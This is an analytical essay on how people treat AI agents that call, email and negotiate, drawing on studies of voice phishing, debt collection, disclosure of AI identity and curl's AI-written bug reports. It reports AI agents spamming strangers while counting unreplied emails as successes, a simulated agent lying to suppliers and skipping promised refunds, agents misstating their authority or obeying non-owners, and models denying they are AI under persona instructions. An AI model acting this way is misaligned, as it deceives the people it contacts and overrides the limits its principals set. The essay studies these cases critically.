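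A causal study would need to compare people who met more bots with similar people who met fewer. Asking users how many bots they see wouldn't be enough, because distrustful people may be quicker to suspect that an account is a bot. Secretly adding AI accounts to randomly chosen forums would give a clear answer, but it would repeat what Reddit's users objected to. A platform could more easily defend removing bots from some regions before others and measuring how often people reply to honest strangers. Suppose the reply rate rose from 20 to 26 per cent where the platform removed bots, and from 20 to 22 per cent elsewhere. Removing the bots would then have added about four percentage points, assuming the regions would otherwise have changed in the same way.

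The platform would also have to vary what it told people. If it announced the removal everywhere, users might become more trusting in regions where the bots were still active. Removing bots quietly in some regions and with an announcement in others would help separate the effect of meeting bots from the effect of hearing about them. Researchers would have to keep counting replies for months to find out whether any lost trust comes back.

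## What happens when AI agents call, write and negotiate?

An AI agent that calls, writes or bargains asks one particular person for something, such as a price, a reply or a payment, whereas a social bot competes for the attention of anyone who scrolls past. In the many encounters that companies and researchers have now recorded, people cooperated readily with some agents and angrily rejected others. Whether they knew they were dealing with a machine explains only part of the difference.

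### Sales calls and price enquiries

In 2026, a radio host at ABC Brisbane took a call from "Daniel", a "real estate assistant" who wanted to talk about property sales. She was about to go on air and took several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI agent. She said the agent did not tell her at first that it was an AI or that it was recording the call, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026).

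A human salesperson could have wasted just as much of her morning, but only by staying on the phone for as long as she did. Jean Burgess, who studies digital platforms at Queensland University of Technology, told the ADM+S Centre that AI was "supercharging" the cold calls people already got. Burgess thinks the agent probably had instructions to stay in its role and steer the conversation back to the sale, much as call centres tell their staff to stick to a script. If so, even someone who directly asks whether the caller is a machine may not get a clear answer. This is one anecdote from someone with a radio programme, and it doesn't show how common such calls are.

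Google's calls to local businesses are better documented. Invoca (2025), which sells call-tracking services, examined calls in which Google's AI asked Invoca's clients for prices between July and November 2025. The number of these calls more than quadrupled from October to November, but they were still less than 1 per cent of all calls to eligible businesses. Businesses didn't answer 26 per cent of the AI's calls, and gave no price in 48 per cent of those they did answer. About 38 per cent of the AI's calls therefore ended with a price (0.74 × 0.52).

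These figures are weak evidence that businesses distrust AI callers. Refusals were most common among pest controllers and plumbers, who often said they need to visit before giving an estimate and would presumably have told a human the same thing. Busy garages and vets also miss calls from people, and Invoca did not report how often human callers went unanswered or failed to get a price. Invoca also has a commercial interest in businesses worrying about these calls. To measure distrust, a researcher would have to have human and AI callers ask the same kinds of business the same questions, then compare the answers.

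At the end of 2025, Google's AI made less than 1 per cent of calls, too few to take up much of anyone's day. The groomer who gets thirty enquiries for every booking was still hypothetical, though the AI's calls to vets had risen more than eighteenfold in a month from a very low base.

### Would people do what an AI scammer asks?

Fraud is harder to study because researchers can't ethically defraud people. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 4,100 American adults. Each heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, made with either an AI voice or a human one, then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 per cent of those who judged an AI caller said they would or might comply. The highest figure was 36 per cent, for a voice that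 imitated a relative.

The 16.5 per cent includes everyone who answered "unsure", so the share who expected to comply was lower. Nobody had money to lose, and everyone listened to a call that many people would never have answered. If only the 19 per cent of Americans who generally take calls from unknown numbers picked up, and they responded as the survey's participants did, about 3 per cent of calls would reach someone who would or might comply. But the survey may also have made people look too cautious, because they could think calmly about a stranger's problem, whereas a real scammer would try to frighten or hurry them. The study is more useful for comparing callers than for predicting how many people would lose money.

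In many of those comparisons, the best AI voices did about as well as human ones. Participants were most likely to comply when they found the caller persuasive, whether or not they thought it was an AI. This suggests that recognising a machine may not protect people from it. However, the same people answered the questions about compliance and persuasiveness, so someone already inclined to comply may have called the caller persuasive for that reason.

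Participants were also suspicious of human callers. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, reports that participants correctly identified 70 per cent of AI voices but recognised human voices as human only 24 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the recording. They may have been suspicious partly because they were listening to scams, since AI voices also seemed less human when they read a scam than when they read something harmless.

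The summary also estimates what such calls would earn. Human scammers on American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while the most successful AI callers would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. This comparison exaggerates AI's advantage, because scam operations rarely pay American wages and some rely on trafficked workers. The profit estimates also depend on survey answers about what people would do. If they are roughly right, a small extra cost per call would wipe out the profit, as with the Storm network's spam.

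### Thank-you emails that nobody wanted

On 22 December 2025, the nonprofit Sage asked ten AI agents in its public experiment, AI Village, to do random acts of kindness. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Over the next four days, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to programmers, teachers and others. They carefully recorded which emails they had sent and counted those as acts of kindness, whether or not anyone had replied.

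On Christmas Day, one of the agents emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for four decades of work. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the incident from the project's logs. Pike replied online that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered the email he received with the word "Stop". Another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness. AI Digest records one warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada, though an AI wrote that account, which may contain mistakes.

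The email to Pike was more honest than most spam. It named the AI model and the project, disclosed that the sender was an AI system, and didn't ask for money. It can't have taken him more than a minute to read. Pike was angry partly at the AI industry, for its spending and its effect on the environment. But he also resented being thanked by a machine, and Willison sympathised, writing that such notes can't feel meaningful. People value a thank-you letter because somebody felt grateful and took the trouble to write, and neither was true here. Labelling a message as AI-written keeps readers from mistaking the sender for a person, but it doesn't give them a reason to value the message.

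The signature named the model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some people blamed Anthropic, which makes Claude but had no part in the experiment. Readers who wanted to complain needed to know that the principal was Sage, though they found the right people quickly. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied publicly to Willison and admitted that the organisers should have acted sooner. By 26 December, the organisers had told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. Later that day they also barred the agents from posting comments or proposing code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

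The organisers had already had a warning, because in two weeks that autumn Claude agents in the village had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained factual errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so few emails can have reached anyone. Willison thinks that no agent should write to strangers, even if its emails are accurate, unless a person reviews each one first. Review would bring back some of the effort that automation removed, and a person who had to read 300 emails before sending them would probably send fewer.

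Other emails hide that an AI wrote them. The essay *AI promotion* criticizes emails in which an AI poses as a writer or artist and flatters the recipient before promoting that writer's or artist's work. It argues that such emails make it harder for sincere people to write to strangers about their own projects, and that a cold email should be either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. By that standard, the thank-you to Pike failed despite its label, because it was an impersonal message with a personal tone.

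### Bug reports at curl

The open-source project curl has dealt with AI-written messages for much longer, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published how many of them were useful. Curl transfers data over the internet, and perhaps 30 billion copies run on phones, cars and televisions. Anyone who finds a security flaw can report it privately to a small team. Starting in 2019, the project paid rewards for genuine flaws, from $500 for minor ones to $10,000 for critical ones.

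Before AI, finding a flaw to report took time and effort, so there were fewer reports and more of them were right. In a talk described in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg explained that people could now ask a chatbot to find a flaw and make it sound terrible, then send the result. In May 2025, one report described an attack in convincing detail, including output from a debugging tool. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

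In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. By July 2025, that year's figure was about 5 per cent, and about a fifth of all reports were what Stenberg called AI slop, according to his post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The team therefore had to examine about 19 false reports to find each real flaw, up from five or six.

Unlike the woman with the ringing phone, who could stop answering when too few calls were worthwhile, curl's team had to keep reading reports, because one missed flaw might endanger billions of devices. They tried to make senders more careful. They asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The team banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Stenberg also shamed them publicly, which helped a little. On 31 January 2026,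 curl stopped paying rewards.

Then the reports got better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem, that 15 to 16 per cent of reports again described real vulnerabilities, and that many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reports still involved AI. By October, when he wrote *ignore the slop* (2026), all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI.

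Better AI tools are probably the main cause, although ending the rewards may also have discouraged people who sent reports in the hope of easy money. In an informal poll, developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and most of them had not recently changed their rules as curl had. Reporters could also now include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of the job. The team can check the flaw by running the demonstration, so it doesn't need to trust the reporter, whereas a groomer can't test whether a caller will turn up on Friday.

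The burden kept growing even as the reports improved. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg's post *The pressure* (2026) describes days spent on almost nothing but reports and his wife's worry about his working hours. Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* records the project's announcement that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. A researcher who found a serious flaw during the pause would have had to wait to report it, however honest and careful the report.

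In one week in October, about ten reports arrived a day. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 2026) that the team had decided to handle all but the most serious flaws in public from 26 October. It also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they used AI. This limits how much of the team's attention each contributor can take up, and nobody has to work out which proposals came from a machine.

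Stenberg still objects when people leave all the communication in a report to AI. Such reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and he would like the person to begin with a short paragraph in their own words. Unlike Pike, he doesn't mind getting useful messages from a machine. On 5 November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic emailed curl a list of 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, called that a lot for one message, but added that the project had requested it, since a colleague had signed curl up for the service about a week earlier.

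### What bargaining needs

A negotiation depends more on who is involved than a bug report does. A bug report can be useful whoever sends it, because the recipient can check it. Suppose a boarding kennel's agent phones a groomer and offers her ten dogs a week if she cuts her price from $60 to $50. To say yes, she needs to believe that the agent has the authority to commit the kennel, that the ten dogs exist, and that somebody on the kennel's side will be worse off if it breaks its word.

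The groomer can't assume that the kennel's agent has the authority to make a deal. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of AI agents, found that the agents repeatedly misrepresented what humans intended and had authorised. Some also obeyed people who weren't their owners. The groomer could therefore make a deal that the kennel never approved, and a clever customer could talk the kennel's agent into a discount.

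The last condition can be written as an inequality. A person keeps a promise when he would lose more than he gained by breaking it. Let *G* be the gain from breaking it, *S* the shame, *R* the harm to his reputation, *D* the damages a court might award and *q* the chance of having to pay them. The promise is credible if *S* + *R* + *qD* > *G*. Suppose that dropping the groomer would save the kennel's owner $30. He would pay $15 to avoid the shame, would lose $10 of other business and faces a one-in-five chance of paying $50 in damages. Breaking his word would cost him $35, so he keeps it. If an agent made the promise and he feels no shame about breaking it, the cost falls to $20 and he breaks it. If the groomer also can't trace the agent to him, the cost falls to zero.

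The owner may still feel some shame about what his agent promised, but Nils Köbis and colleagues provide evidence that delegation weakens it in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead had an AI report the rolls and set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty. They didn't have to tell the AI to lie, because they could leave it to work out how to make money.

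Köbis and colleagues also found that language models carried out openly dishonest instructions more often than human helpers did. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced it more than general reminders about ethics did. The experiments involved small sums and no face-to-face contact, so the results may not carry over to a kennel owner who meets the groomer every week. But they suggest how a false claim can enter a negotiation without anyone deciding to lie. For example, the owner might tell the agent to get the best price, and the agent might invent a rival offer.

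The newsletter *Claude formed a price cartel* gives a second-hand account of similar behaviour in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6, running an imaginary vending-machine business with instructions to maximise its bank balance, lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. No real customers lost money, and a company would probably give its agent more careful instructions.

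A friendly manner doesn't indicate whether an AI agent is honest. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people from many countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures of success. Warmth in a person is at least weak evidence of good will, because it is tiring to fake for long, but an AI agent's operator can get it by adding a sentence to the instructions. Because the agents bargained only with one another, the competition doesn't show whether people would accept worse deals from a warm agent.

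### Do people keep promises to a machine?

The groomer may also have her own agent ask for promises, for example by ringing customers to confirm their appointments. The best evidence on whether people keep such promises comes from debt collection in China. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied more than 22 million overdue debts from 2021 and 2022 at a large online lender that used both human and AI callers. Both kinds of caller tried to get borrowers to say when they would pay.

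The AI callers followed scripts and spoke in an easily recognisable synthetic voice. Borrowers therefore almost certainly knew that a machine was calling, although nobody asked them whether they did. Because the study is about how people treat an obvious machine, its results may not apply to one that people mistake for a human.

Choi and colleagues used two designs. The first, a regression discontinuity design, relied on the lender's rule for assigning debts to callers. AI callers kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan or less (about $42) of principal remaining, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan are much like those who owe 301, so any sudden difference in repayment at the 300-yuan line is probably due to whether people took over the calls.

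The second was an experiment on larger debts, among borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. AI called a random half until the fifth day, when people took over. People called the other half throughout. The table shows how much less the lender had recovered from the borrowers AI called than from the others, in percentage points of the amount overdue.

| Time since the due date | Small debts, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI for the first five days |
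|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 | 9 |
| 30 days | 9 | 0.8 |
| About a year | 5 | 0.7 |

For the small debts, some of the gap comes from pressure rather than the callers' voices. In the first 25 days, people rang borrowers two to four times as often as the AI, and after day five they were also more likely to ring a borrower's parents or colleagues. The gap at two days understates the difference between human and AI callers, because AI was still calling about 80 per cent of the borrowers just above the line.

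The randomised experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Almost nobody rang borrowers' relatives on the first day of calls, yet the gap was already 9 points. It reached 12 points by day five, then shrank quickly once people took over the calls. Human callers also rang more often that day, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the shorter time between their calls explained less than 2 points of the gap.

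Borrowers were about as likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI caller as on a human one. But on the first call they answered, borrowers called by an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Promises made to an AI also seemed to count for less. Among borrowers who spoke to a person, those who promised to pay were 25 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who didn't. Among borrowers who spoke to an AI, the difference was only 13 points.

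Bad record-keeping may explain some of that gap. When a research assistant read 200 transcripts, 16 of the 100 calls that the AI had logged as promises contained none, and 5 of the 100 it had logged as having no promise did contain one. Such errors make promises look less effective than they are. If mislabelled borrowers paid at the same rates as correctly labelled borrowers who had made the same choice, the true difference for AI would be 13/(0.84 − 0.05), or about 16 points, still well short of 25. The comparison also can't prove that a promise to an AI binds less, because people who choose to promise may differ from those who don't, and those differences may change when the caller is a machine. A less binding promise is still the most likely explanation, and it fits earlier research cited by Choi and colleagues in which people found it less unpleasant to behave badly in front of a machine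 than in front of a person.

The effect lasted surprisingly long. Borrowers who had spent a few days with AI callers never quite caught up, even after almost a year of calls from people. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments. Choi and colleagues suspect that the AI calls alienated borrowers from the company. Borrowers may also have concluded that the lender wasn't serious about collecting, but the later human calls should have corrected that impression.

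To test whether any bad start would do the same damage, the researchers looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person. Those borrowers also paid less at first, by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively, but the difference disappeared within days. These human callers were still far more effective than the AI, though, so a person as bad at the job as the AI might have done just as much lasting harm.

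The lasting gap in repayment is small, about 1 per cent of what the lender would otherwise have recovered, and it may hurt only the lender. The lender mostly charged 24 per cent interest, the legal maximum, and some borrowers may have been better off feeling less pressure to pay that day. But if customers feel as little obligation to an AI that rings to confirm a haircut, the groomer could end up with more empty appointments.

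Newer AI callers might do better. The lender's software sorted whatever a borrower said into one of seven categories and chose a scripted reply. Its biggest upgrade, in autumn 2021, raised early repayments by 3 points. Current systems can hold a far more natural conversation, but we can't tell from these data whether that would make people feel bound by what they tell a machine.

### Seventy thousand job interviews

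People responded much better to AI callers in an experiment on job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

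Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get a job offer. They were also more likely to start the job and still be there a month later, and the people hired were no less productive. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. From the transcripts, Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI interviews were more consistent than human ones but still adapted to each applicant, and that this was associated with gathering more of the information recruiters needed.

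Applicants didn't seem to resent being interviewed by an AI. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that they accepted offers at similar rates and rated the interview and the recruiter similarly whether an AI or a human interviewed them. Nearly four in five of those with a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They knew they were choosing an AI, but they may have cared more about booking an interview sooner than about who conducted it.

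About 7 per cent of AI interviews had technical problems, and applicants found the AI less natural to talk to. Recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, adds that some applicants refused to talk to the AI, and that the results may not hold elsewhere because they come from one firm, one country and one type of job.

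The better result could be due to better technology, since the lender's AI was several years older. But the requests also differed. The lender's AI asked people for money they were reluctant to part with, and one reason to pay is to avoid the discomfort of letting someone down. The interviewer asked people to talk about themselves in the hope of getting a job. These applicants had contacted the firm first, knew why it was calling, and knew a human would make the decision, so they had to rely very little on the three assumptions. The trial is good evidence that people will cooperate with a machine in those conditions, but little evidence of how they would treat one that rang unannounced.

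### Who answers for what an agent says?

Applicants who felt the AI had treated them unfairly could at least complain to the firm. Customers who use a chatbot on a company's website can too, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the same site said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

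The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

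The decision puts the cost of an agent's mistakes on the principal, who chose to use the agent and can correct it. In the groomer's sum, this keeps *D* above zero even when the agent has no money and feels no shame. But a tribunal of this kind doesn't set binding precedent, and because it awarded damages for misleading information, it didn't have to decide whether a company must honour a price its agent agreed to without permission. The groomer would want to know whether the kennel must do so.

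Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation and knew which company ran the chatbot, advantages people often lack when a stranger calls. Even so, he had to bring a legal claim over a few hundred dollars, which many people would not think worth the trouble. If an AI caller using a false company name had told him the same thing, he would have had nobody to claim against.

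## What happens when an AI says that it is an AI?

A customer who knows which company runs an AI agent can complain to that company, but she may still believe she is talking to a person unless the agent discloses that it is an AI. In most experiments, people cooperated less once they knew they were dealing with an AI, though the drop ranged from almost nothing to about four-fifths.

### Sales calls and dispatch calls

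In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, who were randomly assigned to a human or a voice chatbot. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent, so a chatbot that disclosed sold about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203).

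Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it, and their calls were much shorter. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it had performed as well as proficient staff when customers didn't know what it was. Customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release about the study, adds that the customers were from a financial services company, and that some learned they had talked to a chatbot only after the conversation or after buying. Late disclosure reduced the loss of sales, but those customers had heard the pitch believing it came from a person.

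Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers in China. Before December 2022, an AI dispatcher for the platform YunYou Freight rang the drivers to ask whether they could carry a load. About 85 per cent responded when the AI did not say it was an AI. When it introduced itself as one, the response rate fell by 11 percentage points, to about 74 per cent. More drivers hung up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*.

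| | Sales calls | Dispatch calls |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Buy from a financial services company | Say whether the truck is free for a load |
| Effect of disclosing at the start | Purchases fell by more than 79.7% | Responses fell by 11 points, or about 13% |
| Effect on length of call | Much shorter | No clear change |
| What reduced the loss | Later disclosure; experience with AI | Human-sounding speech |

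Buying something is a bigger step than staying on the line, so the two main results aren't directly comparable. The closest thing to a purchase in the dispatch study is a driver's interest in taking the load. According to the study's online appendix, about 35 per cent of drivers were interested without disclosure, and there was no clear change with it (an estimated rise of 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.4 to 4.1). This estimate appears to count drivers who hung up as uninterested. If so, most of the drivers who hung up on hearing the disclosure would probably have turned the load down anyway.

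Even the 11-point drop may not be entirely due to the word "AI". In the appendix's sample calls, the undisclosed AI opened with a bare greeting and named the company only after the driver had replied. The AI that disclosed also named the company in its first sentence, so some drivers may have hung up because they recognised a business call.

### Why the effects differ so much

The most likely reason is that the callers made different requests. Someone who buys a financial product commits money and has to rely on what the caller says about it. A driver who says his truck is available commits to nothing, because a human discusses the price with him later. He may also miss paid work if he hangs up.

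Technology and familiarity may also have mattered. More people had dealt with talking software by 2022 than when Luo and colleagues ran their study, and experience with AI softened the reaction even in that study. If YunYou's AI sounded artificial, many drivers may have guessed what it was and learned nothing new from the disclosure. The disclosure was also easy to miss, since the AI called itself the company's "dispatcher" a sentence later. Both companies disclosed at the start of the call, so timing doesn't explain the gap between their main results, though it clearly affected sales within Luo's study. To separate the other explanations, a researcher would have to use one AI caller for both kinds of request.

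Xu and colleagues also had the AI use hesitations such as "uh" and "well" with some drivers. Drivers who heard both the disclosure and the hesitations were 15 points more likely to be interested in the load than drivers who got the plain, undisclosed call. Xu therefore argues that companies can be honest about their chatbots without losing business. The figures for interest support this, but disclosure still reduced responses by about 5.5 points among drivers who heard the hesitations. Listeners also use hesitations to recognise a human, so hearing them may have made some drivers forget that the caller had just said it was an AI.

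### People who admit to using AI

Disclosure can also harm a person who used AI for only part of a job. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment. For example, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Adding that a human had reviewed the AI's work, or that the AI had only proofread, didn't prevent the drop.

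Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why people lose trust in workers who disclose AI use. People who read about such a worker thought the worker's methods less typical and the worker less committed and less authentic, and these impressions helped to explain the loss of trust. The concern about commitment resembles the employer's problem with tailored letters, since a worker who used AI may have made less effort. Losing some trust for that reason is a reasonable response to new information. It is less reasonable if people distrust the worker just for doing something unusual, and that distrust may fade as AI use becomes normal.

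Labels seem to matter less when readers can judge a message without relying on its sender. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The argument persuaded all three groups about equally. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain notice that a system was an AI also had little effect. It did not change people's opinion of the system, perhaps because they already knew it was an AI.

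### Games in which only the label changes

Labelling a partner as human or a bot can affect people even when the label is false, so researchers can use false labels to separate the label's effect from that of the partner's behaviour. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a single partner. Some played with a human and others with a bot, and about half were misinformed about which they had.

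People cooperated with bots in 46 per cent of decisions and with humans in 41 per cent, largely because cooperation between humans broke down over time. But people who believed they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. The difference was not significant in the first round, but it was by the second, whatever their partner had done.

The gap persisted through all fifty rounds. The bot may have contributed, because it also learned from the game. When people did not cooperate, it lowered its expectations and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 players that people did better if they treated the bot like a human, but those players behaved no differently.

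*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players couldn't see their own label. In each of ten rounds, groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled "Human" (£0.725 a round compared with £0.879).

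Other players left those labelled "AI" out of deals a little more often, but worse terms accounted for about 71 per cent of the gap between them and players labelled "human". When a player with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, the opening offer averaged 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI". The gap hardly changed over ten rounds, even though the supposed AIs were people playing by the same rules.

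In half of the experiment, the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, and the gap was almost the same, though the data leave room for a modest difference between the two versions. This suggests that the gap is not only due to people reasonably offering less to an AI that they think has no use for money. So a groomer who lets an AI agent bargain with her shampoo supplier could pay more because the agent is labeled as an AI, however well it negotiates. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) kept AI help secret from other players in a negotiation game, and warns that the cooperation it observed might disappear if they knew.

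### Prejudice, or the value of a false belief?

Researchers disagree about what these losses mean. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales mainly to people's subjective view of machines, since the chatbots were good at the job. In the INFORMS release, Luo argues that chatbots cut labour costs, which lets companies charge less for products. On this view, a customer who hangs up on a competent chatbot turns down a useful service. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that partly supports this. In one study it describes, people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but liked them less once they knew.

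The opposing view is that disclosure removes an advantage the sender should never have had. People are patient with human callers partly because the caller is spending time too, and they may find it hard to refuse a person directly. If a customer buys from an AI for those reasons, the sale depended on the mistaken belief that the caller was human. On this view, being curt with a chatbot is no more prejudiced than skipping a recorded announcement.

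Sales figures alone can't show whether customers are better off when a chatbot discloses that it is an AI. Suppose an undisclosed chatbot sells a product to 100 people and a disclosed one sells it to 20. If 30 of the 100 benefit by $50 each and the other 70 lose $20 each, the buyers gain only $100 in total. If the 20 who still buy after disclosure are all among those who benefit, they gain $1,000, so disclosure helps customers overall. But if 80 of the 100 benefit, the undisclosed chatbot's buyers gain $3,600, and disclosure costs customers $2,600. The share of buyers who later cancelled or complained would be better evidence than the number of sales.

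The bargaining game most clearly supports the charge of prejudice, because the players labeled as AI had done nothing to deserve worse offers. Ishowo-Oloko's game shows more directly that such a reaction can be wasteful, since people who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more. Neither game involves a stranger who might be lying about a loan. The two sides have little to argue about in the dispatch calls, because YunYou apparently lost few interested drivers by disclosing the AI. People also accept a disclosed AI when it offers something they want, as most of the job applicants did when Jabarian and Henkel let them choose.

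Even if the reaction is prejudice, that alone doesn't justify an AI hiding what it is. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that an AI can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree to the deception in advance. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to prevent discrimination. But jurors at an audition know that information is being withheld from them, while a person who takes an undisclosed AI call doesn't. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), favours a right to know in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

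If people reject AI callers because they see no benefit to themselves, telling them how they benefit might help. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial of this, *Justification for AI Use*, with 8,000 customers of a large technology company. An AI calls customers to arrange an appointment, and with half of them it adds a sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example because this allows earlier appointments. The main outcome is whether the customer books. The registry entry listed no results as of June 2026.

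Because both groups get an AI caller, the trial can't measure how much disclosure hurts the results. According to the registration, everyone due for a call on a given day hears the same introduction. If so, the trial compares about 26 days of calls, and a few unusually busy days could affect the result more than would be expected in a trial of 8,000 customers.

### Why senders stay silent

Whatever causes the penalty, it gives senders a reason not to disclose. Out of 1,000 drivers, YunYou's plain AI would get about 850 responses if it didn't disclose that it was an AI and 740 if it did. Luo's company would lose about 80 of every 100 sales by disclosing. At curl, people stopped admitting that AI had written their bug reports once they saw how the project treated those who did.

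Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the use of AI than when the sender discloses it, so staying silent is risky. Let *d* be the trust a sender loses by disclosing, *e* the trust lost through exposure, and *q* the chance of exposure. On average, a sender loses less trust by staying silent if *qe* < *d*. For example, if disclosure reduces trust by 16 per cent and exposure would reduce it by 32 per cent, a sender loses less by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half.

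A professor who will see the same students all term has good reason to worry that hidden AI use will be discovered. An AI caller has much less reason to worry, since most people can't reliably tell a machine from a person. A fraudster who drops each name after a day also has no reputation to protect, and so loses almost nothing if exposed. Honest businesses that plan to call again therefore have the most reason to disclose, but their disclosure protects people least. Schilke and Reimann likewise warn that the loss of trust after disclosure encourages concealment and falls on those who comply with disclosure rules.

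Disclosure may reduce trust most while it is rare. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that in Jakesch's Airbnb study, describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. If nearly every caller were an AI, a company might lose little trust by admitting it, but the first companies to disclose don't have that protection.

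A company that gives its AI caller a friendly name and a personality may also make it less likely to admit to being an AI, even if the company never asked it to hide this. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) used 7,000 text conversations and 42,000 voice tests to see whether AI models admit to being AI when a user asks directly. The models often did under ordinary instructions, but much less often when the instructions gave them a human character, such as a woman called Jane, and almost never under some instructions to hide that they were AI.

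Gausen and colleagues want developers to build models that always answer truthfully when asked whether they are an AI, whatever role they are playing. That would help people who think to ask, but many wouldn't, because people rarely suspect a caller who sounds ordinary.

### When only some callers disclose

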